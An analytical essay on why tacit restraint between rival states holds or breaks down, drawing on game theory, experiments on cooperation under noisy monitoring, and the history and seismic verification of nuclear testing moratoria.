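# Why tacit restraint between rivals breaks down: observability, deniability and technological change

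## What tacit restraint is and what holds it up

Tacit restraint means holding back from an act because a rival holds back too, without a binding treaty. States have practised it over weapons, targets, tests and spying, and how long it lasts depends heavily on what each side can find out about the other. Seismic stations around the world record a large nuclear explosion within minutes, so a state can soon tell if a rival has broken a promise not to set one off. A promise not to hack foreign companies is harder to check, because a company may not find a state's hackers in its network for years, if ever.

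Such restraint takes several forms. In the simplest, each side sees that the other leaves certain things alone and does the same, without either saying anything. In an oral understanding, leaders or their envoys tell each other what they will refrain from doing but sign nothing. Governments can also make separate public announcements of restraint, which each can withdraw on its own, as nuclear powers have done with moratoria on testing. In practice these forms are sometimes combined. The 2015 understanding between the United States and China on commercial cyber espionage, for example, involved both private talks and public statements. None of these forms includes a court or inspectors with a right of entry.

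Some writers use "tacit" more strictly. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011) reserves the word for attempts to influence a rival's policy through behaviour rather than formal or informal diplomatic exchange, which excludes press statements. But the article also grants that states rarely rely on deeds alone or talk alone, and that the theory becomes more relevant the more they rely on deeds. That makes the wider usage reasonable, since a declaration that nobody can enforce gets most of its credibility from what the declaring state does next.

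Holding back because a rival does is also different from having no wish to act, though the two can look identical from outside. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered the previous September to extend it for a year. Washington never formally replied, according to a Kremlin aide cited in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Both arsenals were still under the caps. Axios then reported that the two governments were close to a deal to keep observing the limits. Twelve days later, RFE/RL's *New START* recounts, a senior State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no such agreement. By August, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow saw no point in making further offers.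 Restraint exists only where each side would be more likely to act if the other did. Even if both arsenals had stayed below 1,550 throughout, that would not have shown restraint, because each side might have had nothing ready to add.

### Why rivals settle on simple lines

Much later writing on tacit restraint builds on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) used "tacit bargaining" for bargaining in which communication is incomplete or impossible. He had in mind, among others, rivals who could talk but would not trust any agreement they reached. Before the question of cheating comes up, such rivals have to arrive at the same rule without drafting it together.

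Schelling tried the problem out on acquaintances with a set of puzzles. In one, two commanders each want as much of a map as they can get, but neither wants a battle. Each must order troops to a line without consulting the other. The troops fight if the lines overlap or leave a gap. Fourteen players on each side drew their line exactly along the river. The fifteen who avoided the river drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have kept the peace. The river was the one feature that each player could be confident the other had also picked out, even though it did not divide the land fairly. The map had several roads, so a player who chose a road could not be confident that the other had chosen the same one. Schelling called features like the river focal points.

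Extra detail can easily disrupt this kind of coordination, as Schelling showed with a tax puzzle. When players were told only that one person earned $100 and the other $150, most split a shared bill in proportion to income. When he added family size, spending habits and other data, most fell back on an even split. The added information gave players more ways to justify a fair split, so they had less reason to expect that they would both choose the same one.

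The samples were small, Schelling himself described them as unscientific, and a questionnaire about prize money is weak evidence about governments. He wrote that the limits on the Korean War and the non-use of gas in the Second World War were more persuasive evidence that limited war was possible than his whole analysis. His analysis offered an idea of where to look for the terms of a silent agreement.

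Gas was his best example. "Some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. Rivals might have settled on gas only against soldiers, only for defenders, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been more sensible or even-handed than a complete ban. But neither side could have guessed which of them the other had in mind, while "no gas" required no guessing. Schelling made the same argument about nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence* (1966), from which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long passages. If a side may use ten, he asked, why not eleven, or a hundred? He argued that when rivals bargain through actions, each has to show its proposal in the pattern of what it does, which leaves little room for detailed conditions. In the Korean War, for example, American aircraft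 did not bomb across the Yalu River, and the other side left American bases in Japan alone.

A conspicuous line also gives a retreating party somewhere to stop. A bargainer who comes down from 60 per cent can hold firm at 50, but if he goes to 49 he looks as if he will keep conceding. Schelling thought this was part of why such limits hold, since once a state has crossed one, nobody can be sure of finding another in time.

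Tacit restraint does not require a signed agreement, and signing one may add little. The European belligerents of the Second World War had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, but Schelling denied that the Protocol explained why they did not use gas. He saw it as an agreement they could keep if they chose, under threat of retaliation in kind. His statement that gas went unused is too broad, since Japan used it in China. But Chinese forces had little means of retaliating in kind, so the exception fits his explanation better than it fits a legal or moral one.

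Signalling can also work in one direction. In another of Schelling's games, one player proposes a letter and the umpire then cuts off all communication. Most players on both sides still chose that letter, because it was the only one proposed. A state that announces its own abstention can likewise set the point on which a silent rival may settle, though the rival may also ignore it. Schelling saw that a government might want a conflict to look impossible to limit, to frighten the other side out of starting one.

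His examples of gas, atomic bombs and armies crossing rivers are all acts that the victim can hardly miss, though he had little reason to dwell on this. When acts are this visible, a simple rule is also easy to check. A single gas shell proves that "no gas" no longer holds, while "some gas" would have left both sides counting shells. But a simple rule cannot make a hidden act visible, so "no spying on companies" is much harder to check than "no gas", even though it is about as simple.

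### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated dealings

Rivals who agree on a line still need a reason to keep to it. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod asked how egoists with no central authority over them come to cooperate, and gave the example of two industrial countries with trade barriers. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two rivals decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hold back or to act. The best outcome for each is to act while the other holds back. The second best is that both hold back, the third is that both act, and the worst is to be the only one holding back.

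Each side does better by acting, whatever its rival does. Acting gains an advantage over a rival that holds back and avoids falling behind one that acts. Both sides therefore act, and both end up worse off than if both had held back, even though neither has miscalculated. Exchanging promises beforehand would not have helped, since each would still have gained by breaking its own.

If the same two rivals expect to face the same choice every year for many years, however, each must weigh the short-term gain from a breach against the later loss of the other's restraint. The best-known strategy for imposing that loss is tit-for-tat, in which a rival holds back at first and then does whatever the other did in the previous round. A breach then brings one round of advantage, followed by retaliation in the next. How well this works depends on how much each side values the future. A government that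 expects to lose office soon, or to win the whole contest with one move, has little reason to fear retaliation. A known final round also weakens restraint. Nothing deters a breach in that round, so restraint in the round before it earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Some rivalries have a different structure. In a stag hunt, each side likes joint restraint best and breaks it only out of fear that the other is about to. In chicken, both sides get their worst outcome if neither shows restraint, and each tries to make the other give way. According to notes at adambrown.info on an essay by the political scientist Kenneth Oye, repetition improves the prospects of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but may not in chicken, plausibly because a reputation for never yielding is worth more when there are more rounds to use it in. Other rivals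 do not want restraint on any terms. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* simulates arms races that include an opponent who keeps building whatever the other side does. A state that makes a conciliatory first move towards such an opponent loses by it, and it cannot be sure beforehand which kind of opponent it faces.

### What restraint needs, and how it fails

Put together, the reasoning about repeated dealings gives a short list of conditions for restraint between self-interested rivals:

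- Both are better off when both hold back than when both act.
- The injured side notices a breach, and soon enough for it to matter.
- It knows who committed the breach.
- It is able to answer, by doing the same thing or by imposing some other cost.
- The gain from the breach stays below the cost of that answer to the state that committed it.

Oye's shorter version, as given in the notes at adambrown.info, is that tit-for-tat needs a reliable way to tell cooperation from defection (committing the forbidden act) and the ability to punish defectors. According to the notes, rivals may be unable to tell the two apart because they never defined the act well, lack information, or do not control their own agencies. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 2011, first published in 1985) likewise lists imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation and control among the uncertainties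 that complicate arms races. Problems of control are easy to overlook. A president may mean to keep an understanding that an intelligence service is breaking, and the rival, who sees only the breach, has no good way to know what the president intended.

States are also limited in how they can retaliate. Schelling noticed that they tend to respond in kind. If one restricts the travel of foreign diplomats, the other restricts travel in return and leaves fisheries and commerce alone. This habit keeps quarrels contained, but a state with nothing comparable to withhold must either escalate into another field or let the matter go.

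Restraint can therefore break down because nobody sees the breach. The state that cheats then benefits from the breach while its rival continues to hold back, and a rival that suspects this has a reason to cheat too. Restraint can also break down because the injured side sees the damage but cannot tell who caused it, and so has nobody to retaliate against. Finally, a new technology can increase the gains from a breach or weaken retaliation enough that a state breaks restraint even when everyone can see the breach and knows who is responsible. The extreme case is breakout, in which a state defects and gains a decisive advantage before its rival can respond, so the rival's ability to retaliate no longer matters. A technology that only one side has mastered can also undo the shared interest that restraint depends on, since that side may now prefer open competition.

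Weapons outside an agreement, as well as technology, can change these gains and losses. Yeaw complained, RFE/RL reported, that New START had covered "only two blocks out of six" in a grid of American, Russian and Chinese strategic and shorter-range nuclear forces. Washington had accused Russia of halting inspections, but never of exceeding the numerical limits. On Yeaw's account, a limit between two countries had lost its value to one of them because of weapons it didn't cover, including a third country's. *Contra Schelling*, a later critique, places Schelling's model in a contest between two superpowers, and two-player reasoning is a simplification wherever a third state's arsenal affects the choice.

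### Noticing, naming and owning

Writers often conflate three questions that can have different answers in practice: whether a rival learns of an act, whether it learns who did it, and whether the state responsible admits it.

Observability is how likely, and how soon, a rival is to learn that an act took place. Delay matters as much as likelihood, because a breach discovered after five years has already benefited the violator for five years, and the government that ordered it may be gone. The rival must also distinguish the act from something innocent, such as a small earthquake or a failed server. Yeaw said that seismic data showed a magnitude 2.75 Chinese nuclear test near the Lop Nur site in June 2020, but China denies breaking its moratorium. The dispute is over whether the event was a nuclear test, since the location leaves little doubt that a test there would have been China's.

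Attribution is establishing who carried out a detected act. Detecting an explosion on a state's own territory is almost enough to establish who caused it. When an undersea cable is cut or a database is wiped, the damage may be obvious within an hour while the culprit remains unknown for months. Confidence also differs by audience. An intelligence agency may be sure who was responsible because of an intercept that its government will not show to allies, let alone publish. That government knows whom to punish but may struggle to win support from others.

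Deniability, finally, is a state's ability to avoid acknowledging something it did, whether or not others believe the denial. It can outlast attribution, because a state can keep denying an act even after everyone who matters knows it was responsible.

A denial has consequences even when the rival doesn't believe it. Schelling pointed out that a rival reads an open breach of a rule as a refusal to be bound by it. A state that denies the breach avoids sending that message, so the rule stays nominally in force and a rival that would rather not escalate has an excuse to let the matter drop. This can keep a useful arrangement from collapsing over one incident, but it also makes the next breach easier to get away with. It is hard to say in general which effect is stronger.

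A single technology can change how easily an act is detected, how easily it is traced to whoever did it, and how much it yields. Software for breaking into networks copies files and leaves the originals in place, so the owner finds nothing missing. Its operators can route their traffic through machines in uninvolved countries, and one operation can steal more than a human spy could have photographed in a career. These effects compound, because the temptation grows as the odds of detection and of a confident accusation fall. By contrast, better seismometers and reconnaissance satellites have made some acts much harder to hide, which has made restraint over those acts easier to maintain.

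## How detection, false alarms and gains decide whether restraint can last

Assigning values to the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much detection is needed to offset a given temptation, and when detection stops helping. In each period, a rival gets a payoff of R if both show restraint, P if both act, and T, for temptation, if it acts alone, where T > R > P. The weight d, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next period counts compared with the same payoff today.

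Suppose also that a detected breach ends restraint for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Few governments would be so unforgiving, but the assumption is useful because if the threat of losing restraint forever doesn't deter a breach, the threat of a temporary loss won't either.

### The conditions for restraint

Take first a world in which every breach comes to light by the end of the period. A state that always holds back gets R in each period, which adds up to R/(1−d) once later payoffs are discounted. A state that cheats gets T once and P ever after, or T + dP/(1−d). Holding back is at least as good if

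d ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

Now let a breach come to light only with probability p. Cheating once brings an extra T−R today. With probability p it also costs the cheater R−P in every later period, a loss worth d(R−P)/(1−d) today. A cheater who escapes notice is back where it started and faces the same choice again, so it is enough to check that cheating once does not pay. That gives

p ≥ (1−d)(T−R)/(d(R−P))

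False alarms complicate this. Let q be the chance that an alarm ends restraint in a period when nobody has cheated, and let p now be the chance that restraint ends when somebody has. Write W for what continued restraint is worth over and above permanent mutual defection. Restraint brings an extra R−P this period and survives into the next with probability 1−q, so W = (R−P) + d(1−q)W, which makes W equal to (R−P)/(1−d+dq). Cheating raises the chance of losing W from q to p, and the loss falls in the next period. The expected cost of cheating is therefore d(p−q)W. Setting this against the gain T−R gives

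(T−R)/(R−P) ≤ d(p−q)/(1−d+dq)

False alarms narrow the gap between p and q, so a side gains less safety by being honest. They also make restraint less valuable, because it is likely to end soon even if both sides are honest.

Delay works differently. If discovery is certain but takes L periods, the cheater collects T for L periods and only then drops to P. Holding back is at least as good if

d^L ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

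With L equal to one, this is the condition for perfect detection again.

Some round numbers show how these conditions behave. Let R be 3, P be 1 and d be 0.9, and let the temptation vary.

| Temptation T | Lowest workable detection chance p, with no false alarms | Longest workable delay, if discovery is certain | Highest workable false-alarm rate q, if every breach is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 6 periods | 0.44 |
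| 10 | 0.39 | 2 periods | 0.14 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 1 period | 0.05 |
| 25 | none | none | none |

At T=5, restraint can survive even if the rival misses eight breaches in nine. At T=15, the rival must catch two in three. Above T=21, no monitoring is good enough, because a single period of cheating is worth more than all the restraint it forfeits. As T rises, the tolerable delay shrinks even faster than the tolerable share of missed breaches. Monitoring that was adequate for a modest temptation can therefore become useless as the temptation grows, even if its quality stays the same.

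The results also depend heavily on d. If d drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the detection chance needed at T=5 rises from 0.11 to 0.25, and at T=15 no detection chance is high enough to sustain restraint.

False alarms can break restraint even at the low temptation of T = 5. If the rival catches half of all breaches, restraint survives only when the false-alarm rate is below about 0.19. Even at a rate of 0.1, it lasts only ten periods on average before a false alarm ends it, and the rivals keep only about 53 per cent of what permanent restraint would have added to the payoff from mutual defection.

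Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee restraint. If each rival expects the other to act, each does best by acting, however good the monitoring. The formulas cover only the temptation to cheat, so they omit what a state gets when it holds back alone. But a state may never hold back if being cheated for one period would hurt it badly.

### Why breakout voids the threat

All of this assumes that retaliation can push the cheater's payoff down to P. After a breakout, the rival can no longer do the cheater much harm, even if it detects the cheating. Call the cheater's payoff in each later period B. With perfect detection, restraint then requires d ≥ (T−R)/(T−B). With T at 5 and B at 1, as before, d need only be 0.5. With B at 2.5 it must be 0.8, and with B at 2.8 it must be 0.91, which is more than the 0.9 in the example. If B is 3 or more, the cheater does at least as well as under restraint,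 and no d below 1 is high enough to sustain restraint.

If a breakout would leave the rival helpless, detecting it after it is complete is pointless. The rival has to notice the preparations early enough to stop or match them. Deterrence may still work if the breakout needs several periods of visible work, but not if it is over before anyone notices. As in a stag hunt, fear makes restraint even harder to sustain, because a state that would be helpless after its rival's breakout has a reason to attempt its own first.

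### Punishment when nobody has cheated

When false alarms are possible, rivals who have both kept the rule will sooner or later punish each other. Green and Porter (1984) studied this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, using the example of a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices up. Cartel members cannot take a cheat to court, so they are in much the same position as states without a treaty. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others have sold. The price may be low because a firm has secretly sold more than its share, or just because customers were buying less.

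*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) summarises the firms' strategy as restricting output as long as the price stays above a threshold. When the price falls below it, all the firms compete for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. If the strategy is well chosen, no firm ever gains by cheating, so none does, and every firm can work this out. When the price collapses, they therefore all know that weak demand is to blame. They start a price war anyway, because cheating would become safe if low prices went unpunished.

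A temporary punishment of this kind can also preserve more of the gain from restraint than a permanent one. In the worked example with T=5, p=0.5 and q=0.1, the shortest punishment that deters cheating is five periods of mutual defection after each alarm. With this punishment, the rivals keep about 73 per cent of the gain, compared with 53 per cent if the first alarm ends restraint permanently.

Economists have tested the theory on the Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette's review, Glenn Ellison found in 1994 that the railroads colluded quite successfully and that several of the factors he examined helped set off price wars. But the punishments he estimated were too weak to deter cheating, and he found signs of secret price cuts, which should not occur if the theory is right. The price wars were probably a mixture of false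 alarms and responses to actual cheating. The same is likely true of breakdowns in restraint between rival states, so the collapse of an understanding is poor evidence that either side broke it.

### When quicker reports do harm

Faster information helps sustain restraint in the delay formula, but that formula assumes reports are accurate, though late. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) distinguished three changes: a lower interest rate (a higher d), a shorter period in which each side is committed to its action, and a shorter lag before accumulated information reaches the players. When each side sees exactly what the other does, all three have the same effect. When the information is noisy, a lower interest rate always widens the scope for cooperation, but the other two changes always narrow it if the interest rate is already small.

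An example with the earlier payoffs shows how this can happen. Let a period be a month, T be 5 and d be 0.99. Each month's report raises an alarm with probability 0.5 if a rival has cheated and 0.3 if not. Rivals who end restraint at the first alarm cannot sustain it, because alarms are too common in honest months. Suppose instead that the reports arrive together at the end of the year, and that restraint ends only if six or more of the twelve contain an alarm. A year of steady cheating then ends restraint 61 per cent of the time, and an honest year does so only 12 per cent of the time. Restraint can now last, because a rival would not gain overall by cheating for one month or for the whole year.

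This result depends on the rivals being patient. With d at 0.9 a month, a year is too long to wait and the scheme fails. It may therefore be worth waiting before acting on an ambiguous signal, but only if the rivals care about the distant future and a year's head start doesn't amount to a breakout.

### What laboratory experiments found

In the laboratory, researchers can vary the noise and hold everything else constant. Aoyagi and Fréchette recruited 240 students at Ohio State University, who played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round the game continued with a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to d. In most versions, players did not see their partner's choice. Instead, both saw the same number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, with random noise added. The noise had a standard deviation of about 1.4 in the low-noise version, 5.7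 in the medium one and 14 in the high one. One control group got no signal, and another saw exact choices but changed partners after every round.

The results below give the share of the possible gain over mutual defection that partners achieved, alongside the theoretical maximum when both follow the same strategy.

| What players saw | Theoretical maximum | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact choices | 100% | 85% |
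| Low noise | 95% | 77% |
| Medium noise | 49% | 70% |
| High noise | 0% | 47% |
| No signal | 0% | 27% |
| Exact choices, new partner each round | 0% | 42% |

Cooperation fell as noise rose, but much less sharply than the theory predicts. Students often cooperated even in versions of the game where it made no strategic sense. Over a session, they learned to cooperate more where it could benefit them and less where it could not. By the last game, 85 per cent of players opened with cooperation in the versions where it could benefit them, compared with 41 per cent in the others.

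The temptation to cheat in this experiment was mild. Cheating a cooperative partner earned 28 points instead of 25, and mutual defection earned 16, so the immediate gain was a third of the loss from each later round of punishment. In the worked example, that ratio is 1 at T=5 and 6 at T=15. The students coped well with noise, but this is weak evidence that players would do so under the larger temptations, where the margin for noise is smallest.

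*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) varied the temptation as well. Its 384 subjects at a Harvard laboratory gave up 2 points to cooperate, which gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points depending on the version. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8. The noise here affected the moves themselves, because the computer switched a player's choice to its opposite with a known probability. The partner saw the actual move but not the intended one. This resembles the case of a government whose agency breaks an understanding without orders.

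When one move in eight went wrong, players cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds if cooperating gave the partner 3 points, 49 per cent if it gave 4, 61 per cent if it gave 5 and 59 per cent if it gave 8. Theory rules out cooperation between self-interested players only in the 3-point version, where the gain from cheating was twice the loss from a round of punishment, the largest ratio in the experiment. In the 8-point version, players cooperated in 78 per cent of rounds without errors, 82 per cent with one error in sixteen moves and 59 per cent with one in eight. The difference between 78 and 82 per cent was too small to distinguish from chance.

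Players sustained cooperation by changing how they responded to defection. Fudenberg and colleagues call a strategy lenient if it does not punish the first defection, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishing. In the 8-point version, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42 per cent of the time without errors, 77 per cent with few errors and 66 per cent with many. In the same three conditions, they returned to cooperation after a breakdown in 19, 47 and 32 per cent of the cases where they could. Many wrote afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to error.

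Tit-for-tat did badly in these conditions. One mistaken defection sets two tit-for-tat players retaliating in turn until another mistake breaks the cycle. A more popular strategy was to retaliate only after two defections in a row. An opponent can exploit this leniency by defecting every other round, which is never punished. In the 8-point version with many errors, the researchers estimated that 23 per cent of players defected throughout, although they would have earned more by cooperating. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, in 2016, which succeeded.

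In both experiments the two players saw the same evidence. Rival intelligence services usually don't, which makes the problem much harder to analyze in theory. A state may pick up a sign of cheating that its rival doesn't know about, yet believe that the rival is still showing restraint. If the state retaliates, the rival will see an unprovoked breach and retaliate in turn, so the state does better to ignore the sign. But if both sides reason this way, neither ever punishes cheating, and both can cheat safely.

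Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Some players saw their partner's choices exactly. Others received a signal that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. These signals were either shared, so that both partners saw both, or private, so that each partner saw only the signal about the other. In the 2015 working version, which reports on 206 players at New York University, cooperation over all rounds of the last four games was 46 per cent with exact information, 58 per cent with shared signals and 46 per cent with private ones. Cooperation was no lower with noisy signals than with exact information, and the drop from shared to private signals was not significant.

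Leniency again seems to be the reason. With shared signals, a grim trigger strategy that reacted to any bad signal would have kept only 37 per cent of the gain from cooperation, because at least one of the two signals was false in nearly one round in five. Players facing noise gave the benefit of the doubt more often, and with private signals some appear to have kept a running count of good and bad signals. After every game, however, the software showed them the complete record of what both had done, so they could learn from a dozen or so games how often a bad signal had been false. A government may have to wait decades for a rival's archives to provide such a record, if they ever open.

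Colluding firms seem unwilling to rely on private signals. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on the cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to share their sales figures with one another. They also describe experiments by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which players changed partners every round within a group of 6 or 14. Players saw only what had happened in their own pairings, and cooperation collapsed, although it was possible in theory. Restraint among several states, each with a partial view, may be more fragile than the two-player results suggest.

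Evidence on delay is thinner. In a 1999 experiment that Aoyagi and Fréchette review, Timothy Cason and Feisal Khan compared immediate information about contributions to a common fund with delayed but accurate information, and found no significant difference. The game had a fixed end, so it is a weak test of a formula about endless dealings. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied payoffs that fluctuate by chance, so that a player may blame a partner for bad luck. States face the same problem when they judge a rival by the damage they have suffered.

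None of these experiments can show how much noise a real understanding between states would survive. The students played for at most about $50. More importantly, the experimenters fixed the payoffs and told both players the payoffs, the error rate and the chance that the game would continue. The players could not invest in hiding their moves, send each other false signals or develop something that made cheating more profitable. No player could win the whole game in one round. Each student also decided alone, whereas a government's response to an ambiguous signal may depend on which ministry sees it first.

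### Rivals who do not know each other's payoffs

George Downs and David Rocke studied cases in which the payoffs themselves are uncertain. *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke 1990) treats tacit bargaining as a third path between war and negotiation, and as especially relevant to sustaining treaties after states have signed them. Their earlier article with Randolph Siverson compared tacit bargaining with unilateral action and formal negotiation as ways to slow an arms race. Downs and colleagues considered both honest mistakes, which laboratory experiments imitate with noise, and strategic misrepresentation, in which a rival sets out to mislead.

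Deterrence depends on what the would-be cheater believes about p, whatever its true value, so a state has reason to make its monitoring look better than it is. It also has reason to understate its own temptation to cheat, so that the rival trusts it, or to threaten a build-up it doesn't want in order to win a concession. An honest state and a bluffing one could both pause deployments, so the rival has to decide what a pause means. A research project on tacit bargaining in arms races, summarized on the grants database Grantome, used formal analysis and simulation to test how well particular strategies work under bluffing, misinterpretation and doubt about a rival's motives. The formulas above leave out these doubts because they assume that both sides know T, R and P from the start.

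A state's circumstances can also change without its rival knowing. Escobar and Llanes (2015), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, model long-run partners whose private circumstances change over time. In the best arrangements they find for very patient players, an apparently hostile act can signal that a player's circumstances have changed. The other side forgives the act and adjusts its own behaviour to what it has learned, but it begins to punish once the number of such acts becomes suspiciously high. A rival can therefore get away with an occasional breach that its circumstances don't justify, but not with frequent ones.

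## Nuclear tests: a visible act with a hidden lower end

A full-scale nuclear explosion is among the hardest acts for a state to hide, so testing is the standard example of visible restraint. The main nuclear powers have twice stopped testing without a treaty in force. The first halt lasted less than three years and ended when testing openly resumed. The second has lasted about three decades, but alleged explosions now threaten it, and these are so small that outsiders cannot establish whether they took place.

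### The moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while their diplomats discussed a ban in Geneva. No inspectors checked the halt. In late December 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though it would give notice first. The Soviet government had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, began testing in February 1960, and Moscow complained that France's allies would benefit. In late August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It exploded the first bomb on 1 September and more than fifty by early November, including the most powerful ever tested.

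The moratorium broke down although everyone could see these tests. Moscow wanted to try out new weapons and show strength during a crisis over Berlin, and accepted that the Americans would test too. The American response was also slow. The United States fired a small device underground within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The Soviet Union had prepared its series in secret, so it gained a head start even though the tests themselves were public.

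During the first moratorium, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out dozens of hydronuclear experiments to find out whether weapons might go off in an accident. In such experiments, a chain reaction starts but releases very little energy, in these cases less than a pound of TNT would. Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt described the work in a Los Alamos report, *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987). Eisenhower's government had decided that such experiments were not weapon tests, but it did not ask whether the Soviet Union agreed.

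### The moratoria since the 1990s

The present restraint consists of separate national declarations. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* dates the last Soviet test to 24 October 1990. The United States last tested in 1992 and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would make the halt binding, but it is not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. In February 2026 the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda said in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* that the period since North Korea's last test was the longest without a nuclear test since 1945.

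The United States and Russia have both made their restraint conditional. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the Berlin research institute SWP, explains that the American moratorium has a clause allowing tests if another state tests. The United States did not use this clause after the Indian, Pakistani or North Korean tests. Russia has said that it will not test as long as the United States abstains.

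Some nuclear powers have more reason to test than others. The United States carried out 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China carried out only 45, with poorer instruments. The United States also has a substitute for full tests. Since 1992 it has conducted 34 subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and it feeds the results into computer models. SWP puts the cost of the whole programme at $10 billion to $16 billion a year. The experts consulted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, others would follow and have a chance to catch up. On this reasoning, the United States would lose from open competition even if it tested first, so its restraint needs little policing. China has more to learn from a test, and a stronger reason to keep one small enough to escape notice.

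### How monitors detect a test

The test-ban organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network, the International Monitoring System. It will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 were operating in February 2026, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026).

Seismic stations are the main way to detect underground tests. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, producing strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce relatively more shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Compressional waves travel faster, so the time between the arrivals of the two kinds of wave gives the distance to the source. Analysts combine readings from several stations to locate an event, then compare the strength of the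 two kinds of wave to judge what caused it.

Of the other three kinds of station, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, where it carries for thousands of kilometres, and infrasound stations measure pressure waves in the air that are too low to hear. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters to catch radioactive dust, and some also trap radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep up through rock. These radioactive traces are the surest proof that an explosion was nuclear, because a chemical explosion produces much the same seismic waves. But they may take weeks to reach a station, and a well-sealed tunnel may release none. The network picked up xenon after North Korea's first test in 2006 but nothing radioactive after its second in 2009.

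The system works very well for large tests and detected all six North Korean explosions. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) notes that ten known tests from 1990 to 1996 at Lop Nur, China's test site, measured between magnitude 4.9 and 6.5. Floyd puts the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

That figure is a detection threshold, the size below which an act is unlikely to be noticed or told apart from something innocent. Here the difficulty is mostly in telling the two apart. The CTBTO (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that the network registers extremely small events, but the network cannot be relied on to show what caused them. The threshold also varies by location. At an old test site, analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. *U.S. Accuses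 China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, who thought this comparison might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, the energy it releases, by comparing its magnitude with those of past tests whose yields they know. Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine published a widely used relation in 1992 for the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. With m for magnitude and Y for yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT, it is

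m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

One extra unit of magnitude therefore means about 21 times the yield. The event that the United States attributes to China had a magnitude of 2.75, which gives log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45)/0.75, or about −2.27. The explosion would therefore have had a yield of about 0.005 kilotonnes, or roughly 5 tonnes, a hundredth of the network's threshold.

This assumes that the device was coupled, meaning packed tightly against rock so that much of the shock passes into the ground. A state that wants to hide a test can instead decouple it by firing the device in the middle of a large cavity. The blast spreads out before it reaches the walls, and if the cavity is big enough the pressure there is too low to crush the rock. Much less energy then leaves as seismic waves. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, cited by Liang, the most effective decoupling on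 record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The study's estimate for other rock was a factor of 20 to 40, and China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other types of rock.

With those factors, a test that appears to yield 5 tonnes could actually yield 110 to 220. But the estimate depends heavily on the relation used to convert magnitude to yield. John Murphy's 1981 relation for the Nevada test site, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, gives a yield nearly seven times as high for the same magnitude. The State Department's estimate, as SWP reports it, lies between the two.

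| Basis of estimate | Coupled yield | Decoupled by a factor of 20 | Decoupled by a factor of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk relation | 5 tonnes | 110 tonnes | 220 tonnes |
| US State Department | 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| Nevada relation | 36 tonnes | 720 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes |

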